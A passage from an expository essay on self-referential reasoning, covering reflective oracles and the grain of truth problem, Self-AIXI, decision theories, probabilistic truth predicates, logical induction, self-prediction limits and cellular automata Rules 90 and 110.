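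*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. These include a strategy that never defects first. Whatever odds a player gives these strategies, the best reply is also of this type, so each player's list includes the strategy the other actually uses. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be on the list.

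Adding the missing reply to the list doesn't solve the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains. If player 2 adds player 1's best strategy to the list, player 2's beliefs change, and player 2's own best strategy may change to one that player 1 has not considered. If player 1 then adds that strategy, player 1's best strategy may change too, and so on. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large list of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategy on the list the other player is using.

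### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced the tool that later work used to solve the grain of truth problem, an oracle whose answers are sometimes random. The programs they consider can toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle takes a program $M$ and a fraction $p$, and answers the question "Is the probability that $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" $M$ may itself consult the same oracle. For a program that always stops with a 0 or a 1, a *reflective oracle* follows three rules:

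- If the probability is greater than $p$, the answer is certain to be yes.
- If it is less than $p$, the answer is certain to be no.
- If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

Random answers don't prevent a binary search from finding the probability. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle answers no when asked whether the probability exceeds $\frac12$, yes for $\frac14$ and no for $\frac38$, and each further question halves the remaining range. If a question uses the exact probability, the search still converges to it whichever answer the oracle gives.

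Now let $M$ obtain its own code, ask the oracle whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and do the opposite. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle says yes. $M$ outputs 1 when the answer is no, so it outputs 1 with probability $1 - q$. If this were greater than one half, the oracle would have to say yes, so $q$ would be 1 and $M$ would never output 1. If it were less than one half, $q$ would be 0 and $M$ would always output 1. The only consistent possibility is

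$$1 - q = \tfrac12, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \tfrac12.$$

The oracle answers yes half the time, and $M$ outputs 1 half the time. Without an oracle, a program of this kind defeats any predictor that must name its output, but a reflective oracle only has to get the probability right. It also randomizes each answer independently, so asking the same question as $M$ doesn't reveal which answer $M$ received.

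If $M$ instead outputs the oracle's answer, it outputs 1 with probability $q$. The rules then allow $q$ to be 0, $\frac12$ or 1, just as three different forecasts of a bank's failure could each come true. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about programs like this one.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof starts from a complete guess about the oracle and the programs. The guess gives every question a probability of the answer yes, and every program a probability of outputting 1. A rule then specifies which revisions of the guess are allowed:

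- The revised probability of yes must be 1 if the program's guessed probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- A program's revised probability comes from carrying out one step of it. If the first step is a fair coin toss, for example, the result is the average of the guessed probabilities for the two ways the program could continue. If the first step is a question to the oracle, the guessed probability of yes provides the weights for the average.

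A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program, which may itself call the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Suppose we guess the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question, then revise the guess to match how the programs would behave if it were right. A guess that is one of its own allowed revisions is a fixed point and describes a reflective oracle. Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that such a guess exists, because it requires a continuous function, and the revised answer jumps from no to yes as the program's probability of outputting 1 passes $p$.

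Allowing every probability at the jump fills the gap. In Simon's square, the threshold device's curve missed the diagonal only because of such a jump, and a vertical line across the jump crosses the diagonal at one half. Shizuo Kakutani generalised Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow a set of results instead of a single one. His theorem requires that any mixture of two allowed results, and the limit of any series of allowed results, also be allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues checked these conditions and used a version of the theorem that covers infinitely many numbers.

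The proof also covers programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle thus assigns every program definite probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and other programs can ask the oracle for them without running the program.

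Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use reflective oracles to decide reliably whether any given program halts. They also note that a reflective oracle can't be computable. If it were, a program could calculate how likely the oracle was to answer yes to a question about that program, then deterministically contradict the oracle.

### A predictor on its own list

Leike and colleagues fixed one reflective oracle and took as hypotheses all the programs that can consult it. They proved that these hypotheses include both the Bayesian reasoner that uses them and a best strategy given that reasoner's beliefs. This solves the grain of truth problem. To update its beliefs, the reasoner needs its earlier forecasts, which it gets by asking the oracle about its own program, so it never has to run a copy of itself.

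Such a predictor can learn about a device that reacts to its forecasts. Suppose a device queries the oracle each day about whether the predictor's forecast for a light is above one half, and turns on the light if the answer is no. A world with this device is on the list, so the forecasts must converge to the true probabilities. As with the earlier threshold device, any forecast other than one half would be wrong by more than one half, so from some day on the forecast must be exactly one half.

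An example shows how the forecast can balance so precisely. Suppose the predictor gives 80 percent of its belief to the correct hypothesis about the device, and the other hypotheses together predict a 70 percent chance that the light will come on. If the oracle says yes with probability $q$, the forecast is

$$0.8(1-q) + 0.2 \times 0.7.$$

The forecast equals one half when $q = 0.55$. The light then comes on 45 percent of the time, so the forecast is 5 percentage points too high. As the predictor becomes more confident about the device, $q$ approaches one half and the error disappears.

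Kusum showed that a predictor of this kind also learns the copying rule that Solomonoff's predictor missed. The bits between the copies can come from anywhere, even from a process that is not on the list. The proof compares the predictor with an edited version of itself that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and keeps the original forecasts elsewhere. The edited version is on the list as well, so the original can't do much worse. If it takes $K$ bits to describe the rule, the number of forecasts that miss by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

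$$\frac{(K + C)\ln 2}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. With $K + C = 100$, the predictor misses by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence continues.

The same method gives a form of calibration on every possible sequence. This is consistent with Oakes's proof that no deterministic forecasting rule is always calibrated, because Kusum's version groups days by weights that change gradually with the forecast rather than by sharp cutoffs. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half, as in Dawid's example, the forecasts approach one half. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 then get nearly the same weight, so the test doesn't separate the rainy days from the dry ones.

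### What computability in the limit provides

Kakutani's theorem proves that an oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a search procedure whose results approach one. At stage $k$ it considers only the first $k$ questions, rounds the probabilities of the answers to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs each program for only $k$ steps. A computer can then check in finite time whether a set of rounded answers breaks the oracle's rules. If the answers pass, the procedure refines them and adds another question. If it reaches a dead end, it backtracks and tries different ones. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers to any given question converge.

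The resulting oracle is computable in the limit, and so are the forecasts and strategies of reasoners that use it. Ordinary computers can therefore approximate these reasoners in principle. Leike and colleagues compare this to an *anytime algorithm*, which can be stopped at any point to get a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

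### Games between reasoners with the same oracle

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs and each could predict the other perfectly, each would win, so the coins would have to both match and differ.

The players of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this contradiction by using the oracle to compare their options. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be a player's expected rewards for showing heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability

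$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

does so more than half the time. The answer is certain to be yes if heads is better and no if tails is better, and the player does what the oracle says. If the options are equally good, the answer may be random. In matching pennies, the oracle has to make both players choose heads half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and which they do depends on the oracle. The drivers agree because they share an oracle, whose choice serves as a convention. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that real players share an oracle, but speculates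 that members of one culture might come close.

These players know each other's programs. Leike and colleagues also considered players who have to learn about each other. They found that a grain of truth isn't always enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. In one example, based on matching pennies, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win every round by anticipating the pattern. But each player starts out nearly certain that any change of behaviour will lead to zero reward forever, so neither experiments.

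More exploration solves this problem. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players in any computable game do this, the probability that each one's strategy is nearly the best reply approaches 1. The proofs for several players are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

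Leike and colleagues said, without giving a proof, that ordinary Bayesian players would also approach an equilibrium in repeated games with known rules, provided each knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor proved this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and showed that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

Wyeth and colleagues also answered an objection from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who had proved that players fail to learn to predict each other if small random amounts are added to the rewards. The two options are then almost never exactly equally good, so players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues' result covers only computable rewards, which exclude almost all such random amounts. When rewards are computable, the oracle can make two options exactly equally good through the odds it assigns to programs that never stop.

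### Agents that predict their own actions

When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that it will choose the best available action at every later step, rather than predicting what it will do. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, an agent that predicts its later actions from its past behaviour, as it would predict anything else. It then takes the action that looks best given those predictions.

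Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, or wait and get 10 points tomorrow if it then presses the correct one of two buttons. AIXI knows which button is correct, assumes it will press it, and waits. Self-AIXI also knows which button is correct, but if it gives itself only a 5 percent chance of pressing it, waiting is worth 0.5 points, so it takes the 1 point. As it sees itself making good choices, its predictions about itself improve. Meulemans and colleagues explain how this learning can replace long-range planning. An agent that looks one step ahead, and has learned to expect its later self to do so too, in effect looks two steps ahead, and so on.

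Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. Catt and colleagues had assumed that the strategies Self-AIXI considers include its own, but they gave no list of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct one. The argument also needed a technical condition on how well the agent's self-model would perform after an unusual action, and nobody had shown that the condition held for any particular list. Meulemans and colleagues later showed that it fails when the agent's beliefs are of Solomonoff's type.

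The button example suggests why such a condition matters. If the agent always takes the 1 point, it never sees what it would have done the next day, so it may continue to underestimate itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action. The paper proves, without the earlier assumptions, that an agent with this change eventually performs within a small margin of the best possible.

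Meulemans and colleagues removed the separation between agent and environment altogether. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a program for a whole universe, which prints the agent's actions and observations in a single sequence. The agent predicts both with a *reflective universal inductor*, a weighted sum, like Solomonoff's, over all programs that can consult a special oracle. The oracle answers whether the sum itself gives a probability greater than $p$ that the next bit after a given history is 1. As before, it may answer at random when that probability equals $p$.

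They proved that such an inductor exists for every suitable choice of starting weights, and that with probability 1 its predictions converge to the truth in every universe on its list. They don't know whether each choice of weights has only one inductor. The inductor leaves out programs that run forever, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary odds. In exchange, all agents that share the oracle must start with the same weights, look only a limited number of steps ahead, and limit how often they consult the oracle before each action.

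### Choosing after the predictions are correct

An agent that predicts its own actions can treat them as evidence about other agents. Solomonoff's weights favor this, because a universe with two copies of the same agent has a short description. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a second copy adds only a few more, while a particular unrelated agent of the same length adds about 1,000. The universe with the unrelated agent therefore has a starting weight smaller by a factor of roughly $2^{1000}$.

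Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other player will make the same choice. Cooperating gives 3 points with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.7. Defecting gives 1 point with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, an average of 1.3. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate because they compare options in this way, which philosophers call *evidential decision theory*.

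Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow *causal decision theory*, so they judge an action only by what it causes. The players choose separately, so neither choice affects the other. If the other player cooperates with probability $c$, cooperating gives $3c$ points on average and defecting gives $4c + (1 - c) = 3c + 1$. Defecting is one point better whatever $c$ is. Two agents with different decision theories could therefore agree on every probability in the game and still disagree about what to do.

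More experience may not settle the disagreement either. The convergence theorems concern the history that occurs, so they don't guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always cooperates never observes what happens after it defects, so its estimate of 1.3 points may always depend on its starting weights.

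## Computable reasoners that know their own beliefs approximately

A reasoner with a reflective oracle can look up its own forecasts, but no program can reproduce the oracle's answers exactly. An ordinary program has limited time to work out its beliefs, including any beliefs about its own beliefs. Self-referential sentences show how accurate such beliefs can be. The oldest result about such sentences concerns truth.

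### The liar sentence

Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that a language rich enough to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can refer to its sentences by giving each one a number. Suppose it also had a predicate $\text{True}$ that was right about all of them, so that for every sentence $\varphi$ with number $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$,

$$\text{True}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \iff \varphi.$$

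By a construction much like the Python quine, one can write a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to a statement about its own number:

$$G \iff \neg\text{True}(\ulcorner G\urcorner).$$

$G$ is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." Applying the rule for $\text{True}$ to $G$ gives $G \iff \neg G$, a contradiction, so the language has no predicate that satisfies the rule.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. Logicians can define truth for one language in a richer one, which needs a third language to define its own truth, and so on. Or they can accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but then they cannot test within the language whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless sentences about truth become undefined along with the liar sentence.

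### Probabilities with a very small margin

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a third response in 2013, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They replaced truth with probability. Imagine every consistent way of settling all the sentences of a language, and give each a weight so that the weights add up to 1. The probability $P(\varphi)$ is the total weight of the cases in which $\varphi$ is true. Now add a symbol $\mathsf{P}$ to the language, so that it has sentences about these probabilities. The symbol should mean the same as the actual assignment $P$. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an online commentary, first tries an exact requirement, that for all fractions $a$ and $b$,

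$$a < P(\varphi) < b \iff P\big(a < \mathsf{P}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

In words, the probability of $\varphi$ lies between $a$ and $b$ exactly when $P$ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. No assignment can meet this requirement. Let $G$ be the sentence "The probability of this sentence is less than 1," which is equivalent to the statement that $P(G) < 1$. If $P(G) < 1$, then $P$ must assign probability 1 to that statement and therefore to $G$, which is a contradiction. If $P(G) = 1$, then $P$ also assigns probability 1 to the statement that $P(G) < 1$, so the requirement implies that $P(G) < 1$, which is again a contradiction.

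Christiano and colleagues kept only the left-to-right direction of the equivalence. If the probability $P$ assigns to a sentence lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, then $P$ must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. But if $P$ assigns probability 1 to that statement, the sentence's probability may also equal $a$ or $b$.

$P$ must give the sentence "The probability of this sentence is less than one half" a probability of exactly one half. If the probability were 0.6, $P$ would be certain that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so $P$ would be certain that the sentence is false and give it probability 0 instead. If the probability were 0.4, $P$ would be certain that the sentence is true and give it probability 1. When the probability is one half, $P$ is certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of one half. None of these bounds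 settles whether it is below one half, and $P$ gives that a probability of one half.

The margin also explains why such an assignment exists. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as the proof for reflective oracles does, to find an assignment that is certain of all the true interval statements about itself. The theorem requires that the conditions still hold in the limit. If a sequence of probabilities approaches 0.5, they all eventually lie between 0.499 and 0.501, so the requirement to be certain about that interval already applies before the limit. But the probabilities 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on are all below one half, while their limit is not. A requirement to be certain about "at least one half" would apply only at the limit, and the proof would fail.

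The margin allows $P$ to be certain of something false. $P$ gives probability 1 to "The probability of this sentence is less than 1", so it is certain that this probability is less than 1, although it is exactly 1. The error is smaller than any positive fraction.

$P$ also can't be certain of the general principle that it obeys. If it were, it could apply the principle to that last sentence. $P$ could reason that if the sentence's probability were less than 1, $P$ would be certain of that, and therefore of the sentence, so the probability would be 1. $P$ would conclude that the probability is 1 and the sentence is false. It would then give the sentence probability 0, and by the principle it would be certain that the probability is below one half, which contradicts its conclusion. The 2013 paper left open whether $P$ could both obey some weaker principle and be certain of it.

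*How to express self-referential probability* (2015) instead develops the older idea that some sentences are undefined. Its theory may give a problematic sentence's probability only as the range from 0 to 1. It also uses a truth predicate to state what a reasoner knows about its own probabilities.

None of this gives a computable reasoner. If a program could calculate $P$ to any desired accuracy, another program could go through all the sentences of arithmetic and add either each sentence or its negation to a list of axioms, choosing one that still had a clearly positive probability. This would produce a consistent theory that settled every sentence of arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. Gödel proved that no such theory exists.

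### Beliefs as prices

A reasoner with limited time can be unsure about facts that follow from what it already knows. For example, the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ follows from the definition of $\pi$, but most people have not calculated it. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of its axioms.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave a program that assigns probabilities to sentences it can't yet prove or disprove and revises them every day. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the question of how to assign such probabilities. The program treats its beliefs as prices in a market:

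1. On day $n$ it sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence $\varphi$. The share is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 percent.
2. A slow theorem prover publishes a few more theorems each day.
3. *Traders* buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that writes an order for day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The order is a formula that calculates how many shares to trade from the prices up to and including today's, and it has to be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.
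4. A trader's shares are valued in every combination of truth values that the published theorems don't yet rule out. The trader *exploits* the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount in any of these valuations, while its possible gains have no limit.

The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

Suppose the market always prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader can be down is \$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, every share it buys is worth a dollar, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover has published "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", and shares of $\varphi$ and $\psi$ cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents and own at least a dollar's worth of shares, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

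Prices that no trader can exploit are hard to set, because today's orders depend on today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' program lists all possible traders and combines them into one large firm. The firm includes many copies of each trader, with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than its budget. Traders later in the list and copies with larger budgets get less weight, which keeps the firm's total risk finite. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

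The program then looks for prices at which the firm has almost nothing to gain. To show that such prices exist, we can define an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but never moves it below 0 or above 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a given share, buys it for a dollar, or sells it for nothing, so it can't make a profit. The program searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which limits its total gain over all days to one dollar.

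### Beliefs about today's prices

A program computes the prices, so a sentence can include that program's text and state that the price of $\varphi$ on day 100 is below 70 cents. Someone can write this sentence without running the program.

The *introspection theorem* concerns a series of such sentences. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be sentences that some program can write down quickly, one for each day. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be bounds that some program can also specify quickly, and that may depend continuously on the prices so far. Finally, choose margins $\delta_n > 0$ that shrink to 0 and are quick to calculate. Then there are errors $\varepsilon_n > 0$, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day $n$:

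- if $a_n + \delta_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b_n - \delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$;
- if $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \le a_n - \delta_n$ or $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \ge b_n + \delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}) < \varepsilon_n$.

Suppose the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7 and the margin on day $n$ is $1/n$. On day 100, the theorem covers prices between 0.31 and 0.69, prices of 0.29 or less, and prices of 0.71 or more. It does not cover a price of 0.305. By day 1,000, the uncovered strips extend only 0.001 on either side of each bound. On early days the errors may be larger than 1, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

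A trader enforces this. Suppose that on infinitely many days the price of $\varphi_n$ is well inside its bounds, but a share in the sentence stating this costs only 60 cents. A trader's order can depend on both prices, so the trader buys the share. Eventually the theorem prover works through the pricing program's calculation for that day and proves the sentence, which makes the share worth a dollar. The trader then buys the next underpriced share, gaining 40 cents each time and never having much money at risk. A logical inductor can't allow this, so it must learn to raise the price. It can learn this without running a copy of itself, because the traders only compare two of that day's prices. The margin $\delta_n$ is necessary because the trader has to reduce its order gradually as the price approaches a bound.

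### A sentence about its own price

For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "My price on day $n$ is below one half":

$$\chi_n \iff \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < \tfrac12.$$

If the program sets the price at 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 60 cents. At 60 cents the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 60 cents. If the price were at least 10 cents away from one half on infinitely many days, a trader could therefore exploit the market. The same goes for any other fixed distance, so

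$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) = \tfrac12.$$

A price of exactly 50 cents is still wrong, since it makes the sentence false and the share worthless. At 49.99 cents the sentence is true and the share is worth a dollar. A trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above would profit every day, but the rule about continuous orders excludes this trader. A permitted trader might order $1{,}000 \times (0.5 - x)$ shares at a price of $x$ dollars. It buys 10 shares at 49 cents and sells 10 at 51 cents, but trades only a tenth of a share at 49.99 or 50.01 cents, and nothing at 50 cents. Other traders, whose orders change more steeply with price, push the price still closer to 50 cents. The inductor thus learns its price for $\chi_n$ to within a shrinking margin, but can't reliably tell whether that price is below 50 cents.

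The same result holds for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. If each sentence states that its own price is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to values near 80 percent, though it may move away in between.

When the threshold is one half, $\chi_n$ behaves like Dawid's contrary weather. Like Kusum's predictor, the inductor therefore passes only calibration tests whose weights change gradually with the price.

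Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that an agent should not bet according to its probabilities on a sentence of this kind. If so, traders' ability to profit from some other price is a poor reason to believe $\chi_n$ to degree one half, since the price itself determines what the bet pays. The objection has less force for ordinary statements about prices. The truth of "The price of $\varphi$ is between 30 and 70 cents" does not depend on that sentence's own price, so underpricing it is a mistake.

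### Beliefs about later prices

A logical inductor also learns about the probabilities it will assign in the future. Its probability for a sentence today approaches the probability it expects to assign later, so it can't keep expecting to become more confident. If it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95 percent, it gives the sentence at least about 95 percent on that supposition, even if today's probability is low. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning.

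The trust doesn't extend to sharp thresholds in paradoxical cases. Consider the sentence "The inductor will give this sentence a probability below one half on a certain later day." The inductor gives it a probability near 0 conditional on the later probability being one half or more, because the sentence would then be false by definition. If the condition is instead that the later probability will be extremely close to one half, on either side, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of about one half.

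Its trust in its axioms is limited in a similar way. If arithmetic is consistent, an inductor that uses the axioms of arithmetic learns to be nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof shorter than $f(n)$ symbols, for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows. But the probability it assigns to the statement that no contradiction has a proof of any length stays away from 0 and 1. The same is true of every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. A true general statement about the inductor's own probabilities can be one of these sentences, in which case the inductor will never become certain of it, however many instances it sees.

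### Speed, cost and the physical machine

Learning can take a very long time, and no program can calculate in general how long. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price that falls outside a margin after the named day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar, so the second search will succeed once it tries a small enough margin. But no program can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is a theorem.

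This doesn't rule out a known speed of convergence for some particular series of sentences, but the introspection theorem doesn't give one. For example, we can't use it to determine whether $\varepsilon_n$ has fallen below 0.1 by day 1,000. Someone could calculate that day's prices and compare them, but would learn nothing certain about the next day.

Garrabrant and colleagues compared their program to Solomonoff's predictor as a theoretical ideal and did not intend it for practical use. It has to consider more and more traders and search for suitable prices by brute force. It also cannot concentrate on one question, such as a particular conjecture. They suggested that a small set of very fast traders, with approximate prices, might work well in a limited field, but they had not tried it.

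A logical inductor learns what its pricing program calculates, which is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on the computer running it. Suppose a much larger version of the robot in the room ran the program, and a faulty memory chip changed the price of $\varphi$ on day 100 from 0.4 to 0.9. The sentence "The price of $\varphi$ on day 100 is below one half" would still be true, because it is about the correct calculation, not the number in the robot's memory. The theorem prover would never report the fault, or whether the lamp was on. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some sentences in the market could be about the bits in a webcam image, so the same program would learn from observations as well as proofs. The robot could then learn about its memory chips as it learns about the lamp, if it had a sensor pointed at them.

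## Whether a reasoner can know its decision before making it

A chess computer that spends an hour computing each move may store its complete code as data, with plenty of memory to spare, and have no tendency to defy predictions of its moves. After ten minutes, it may still be unable to predict its move because it hasn't finished computing it. This shortage of time is different from the delay in Wolpert's time-delay lemma, which even an infinitely fast computer could not avoid.

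### A predictor for every decider

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, models a decider as a program that takes a problem and either answers yes, answers no, or never answers. No general method can determine from every decider's program and problem which of these will happen, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Lloyd adds that no general method can tell predictable decisions from unpredictable ones.

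But real deciders have deadlines. A dog that has not decided to flee in time has to fight. Lloyd therefore counts silence at the deadline as a "no", which makes every decision predictable in principle. A predictor can run the decider's program up to the deadline and see what it does, but this takes at least as many steps as the decision.

No method that predicts every decider correctly can always be much quicker than running the decider. Suppose each decider has a million steps to answer, and a predictor P is right about all of them. The earlier program D runs P on D's own code and prints the opposite of P's answer. Beyond the steps P takes, D needs, say, 1,000 more to rebuild its code and reverse the answer. If P answered within 999,000 steps, D would print the opposite by the deadline and P would be wrong. P must therefore take more than 999,000 steps on D. A predictor that runs every program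 for a million steps does predict D correctly. At the deadline, D is still running the predictor and has printed nothing, which counts as "no". The predictor then correctly answers "no", but only after the deadline has passed.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument in 1965 to prove that programs with enough extra time can answer questions that no program can answer without it. This result is called a *time hierarchy theorem*. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a version for time limits that grow with the length $n$ of the problem. For example, there are yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but no program can answer in about $n^2$ steps. The theorem requires a gap between the two limits because a universal machine, which can run any program, is slower than the programs it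 runs. A good universal machine takes about $t \log t$ steps to run a program that takes $t$ steps.

The word "about" allows for constant factors, which can be large. By the *linear speed-up theorem*, any Turing machine has a counterpart that does the same work in, say, a hundredth of the steps, plus the time to read the problem. The counterpart uses a larger set of symbols, so each of its steps does more. Similarly, someone with a computer a hundred times faster than the chess computer could run the same program and know the move in 36 seconds. The chess computer can't do this, because any simulation it runs has to use its own processor.

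Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision takes longer than making it, and that this is why people feel free even if their brains are deterministic. The proof shows that any method for predicting all deciders must be slow on some of them. It doesn't support Lloyd's further claim that predicting people takes, on average, at least as much computation as they put into deciding, because nearly everyone could still be quick to predict. In Lloyd's own example, lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, while Lloyd's wife already knew the order would be the half plate of chile rellenos, as it always was.

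A theorem of this kind also cannot show that one particular decision is hard to predict. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single answer just prints it. For any yes-or-no decision, either "print yes" or "print no" gives the right prediction almost at once, but the difficulty is knowing which one to use.

### Skipping ahead in a row of cells

Some processes seem to have no quick predictor. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its state after $n$ steps is to go through all $n$ steps. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), Wolfram's principle is that some computations have shortcuts but most non-trivial ones do not.

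Wolfram's best-known examples are simple cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and at every step a rule sets each cell's new colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Wolfram numbered them.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and otherwise becomes white. Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and let $\oplus$ give 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. If $c_i(t)$ is the colour of cell $i$ at tick $t$, then

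$$c_i(t+1) = c_{i-1}(t) \oplus c_{i+1}(t).$$

Applying the rule twice gives

$$c_i(t+2) = c_{i-2}(t) \oplus c_i(t) \oplus c_i(t) \oplus c_{i+2}(t) = c_{i-2}(t) \oplus c_{i+2}(t),$$

because $c_i(t) \oplus c_i(t)$ is always 0. Two ticks therefore follow the same rule as one, but with cells twice as far away. Doubling the distance ten times gives

$$c_i(t+1024) = c_{i-1024}(t) \oplus c_{i+1024}(t).$$

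One operation gives the colour of a cell 1,024 ticks ahead, while working it out tick by tick would take 524,800. Other numbers of ticks need a few jumps. For example, one can cover 1,000 ticks by updating the whole row six times, with jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8.

Rule 110 is almost as easy to state. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes it as follows. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. All other cells stay the same. Yet Cook proved that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, given a suitable starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that it can do so reasonably fast.

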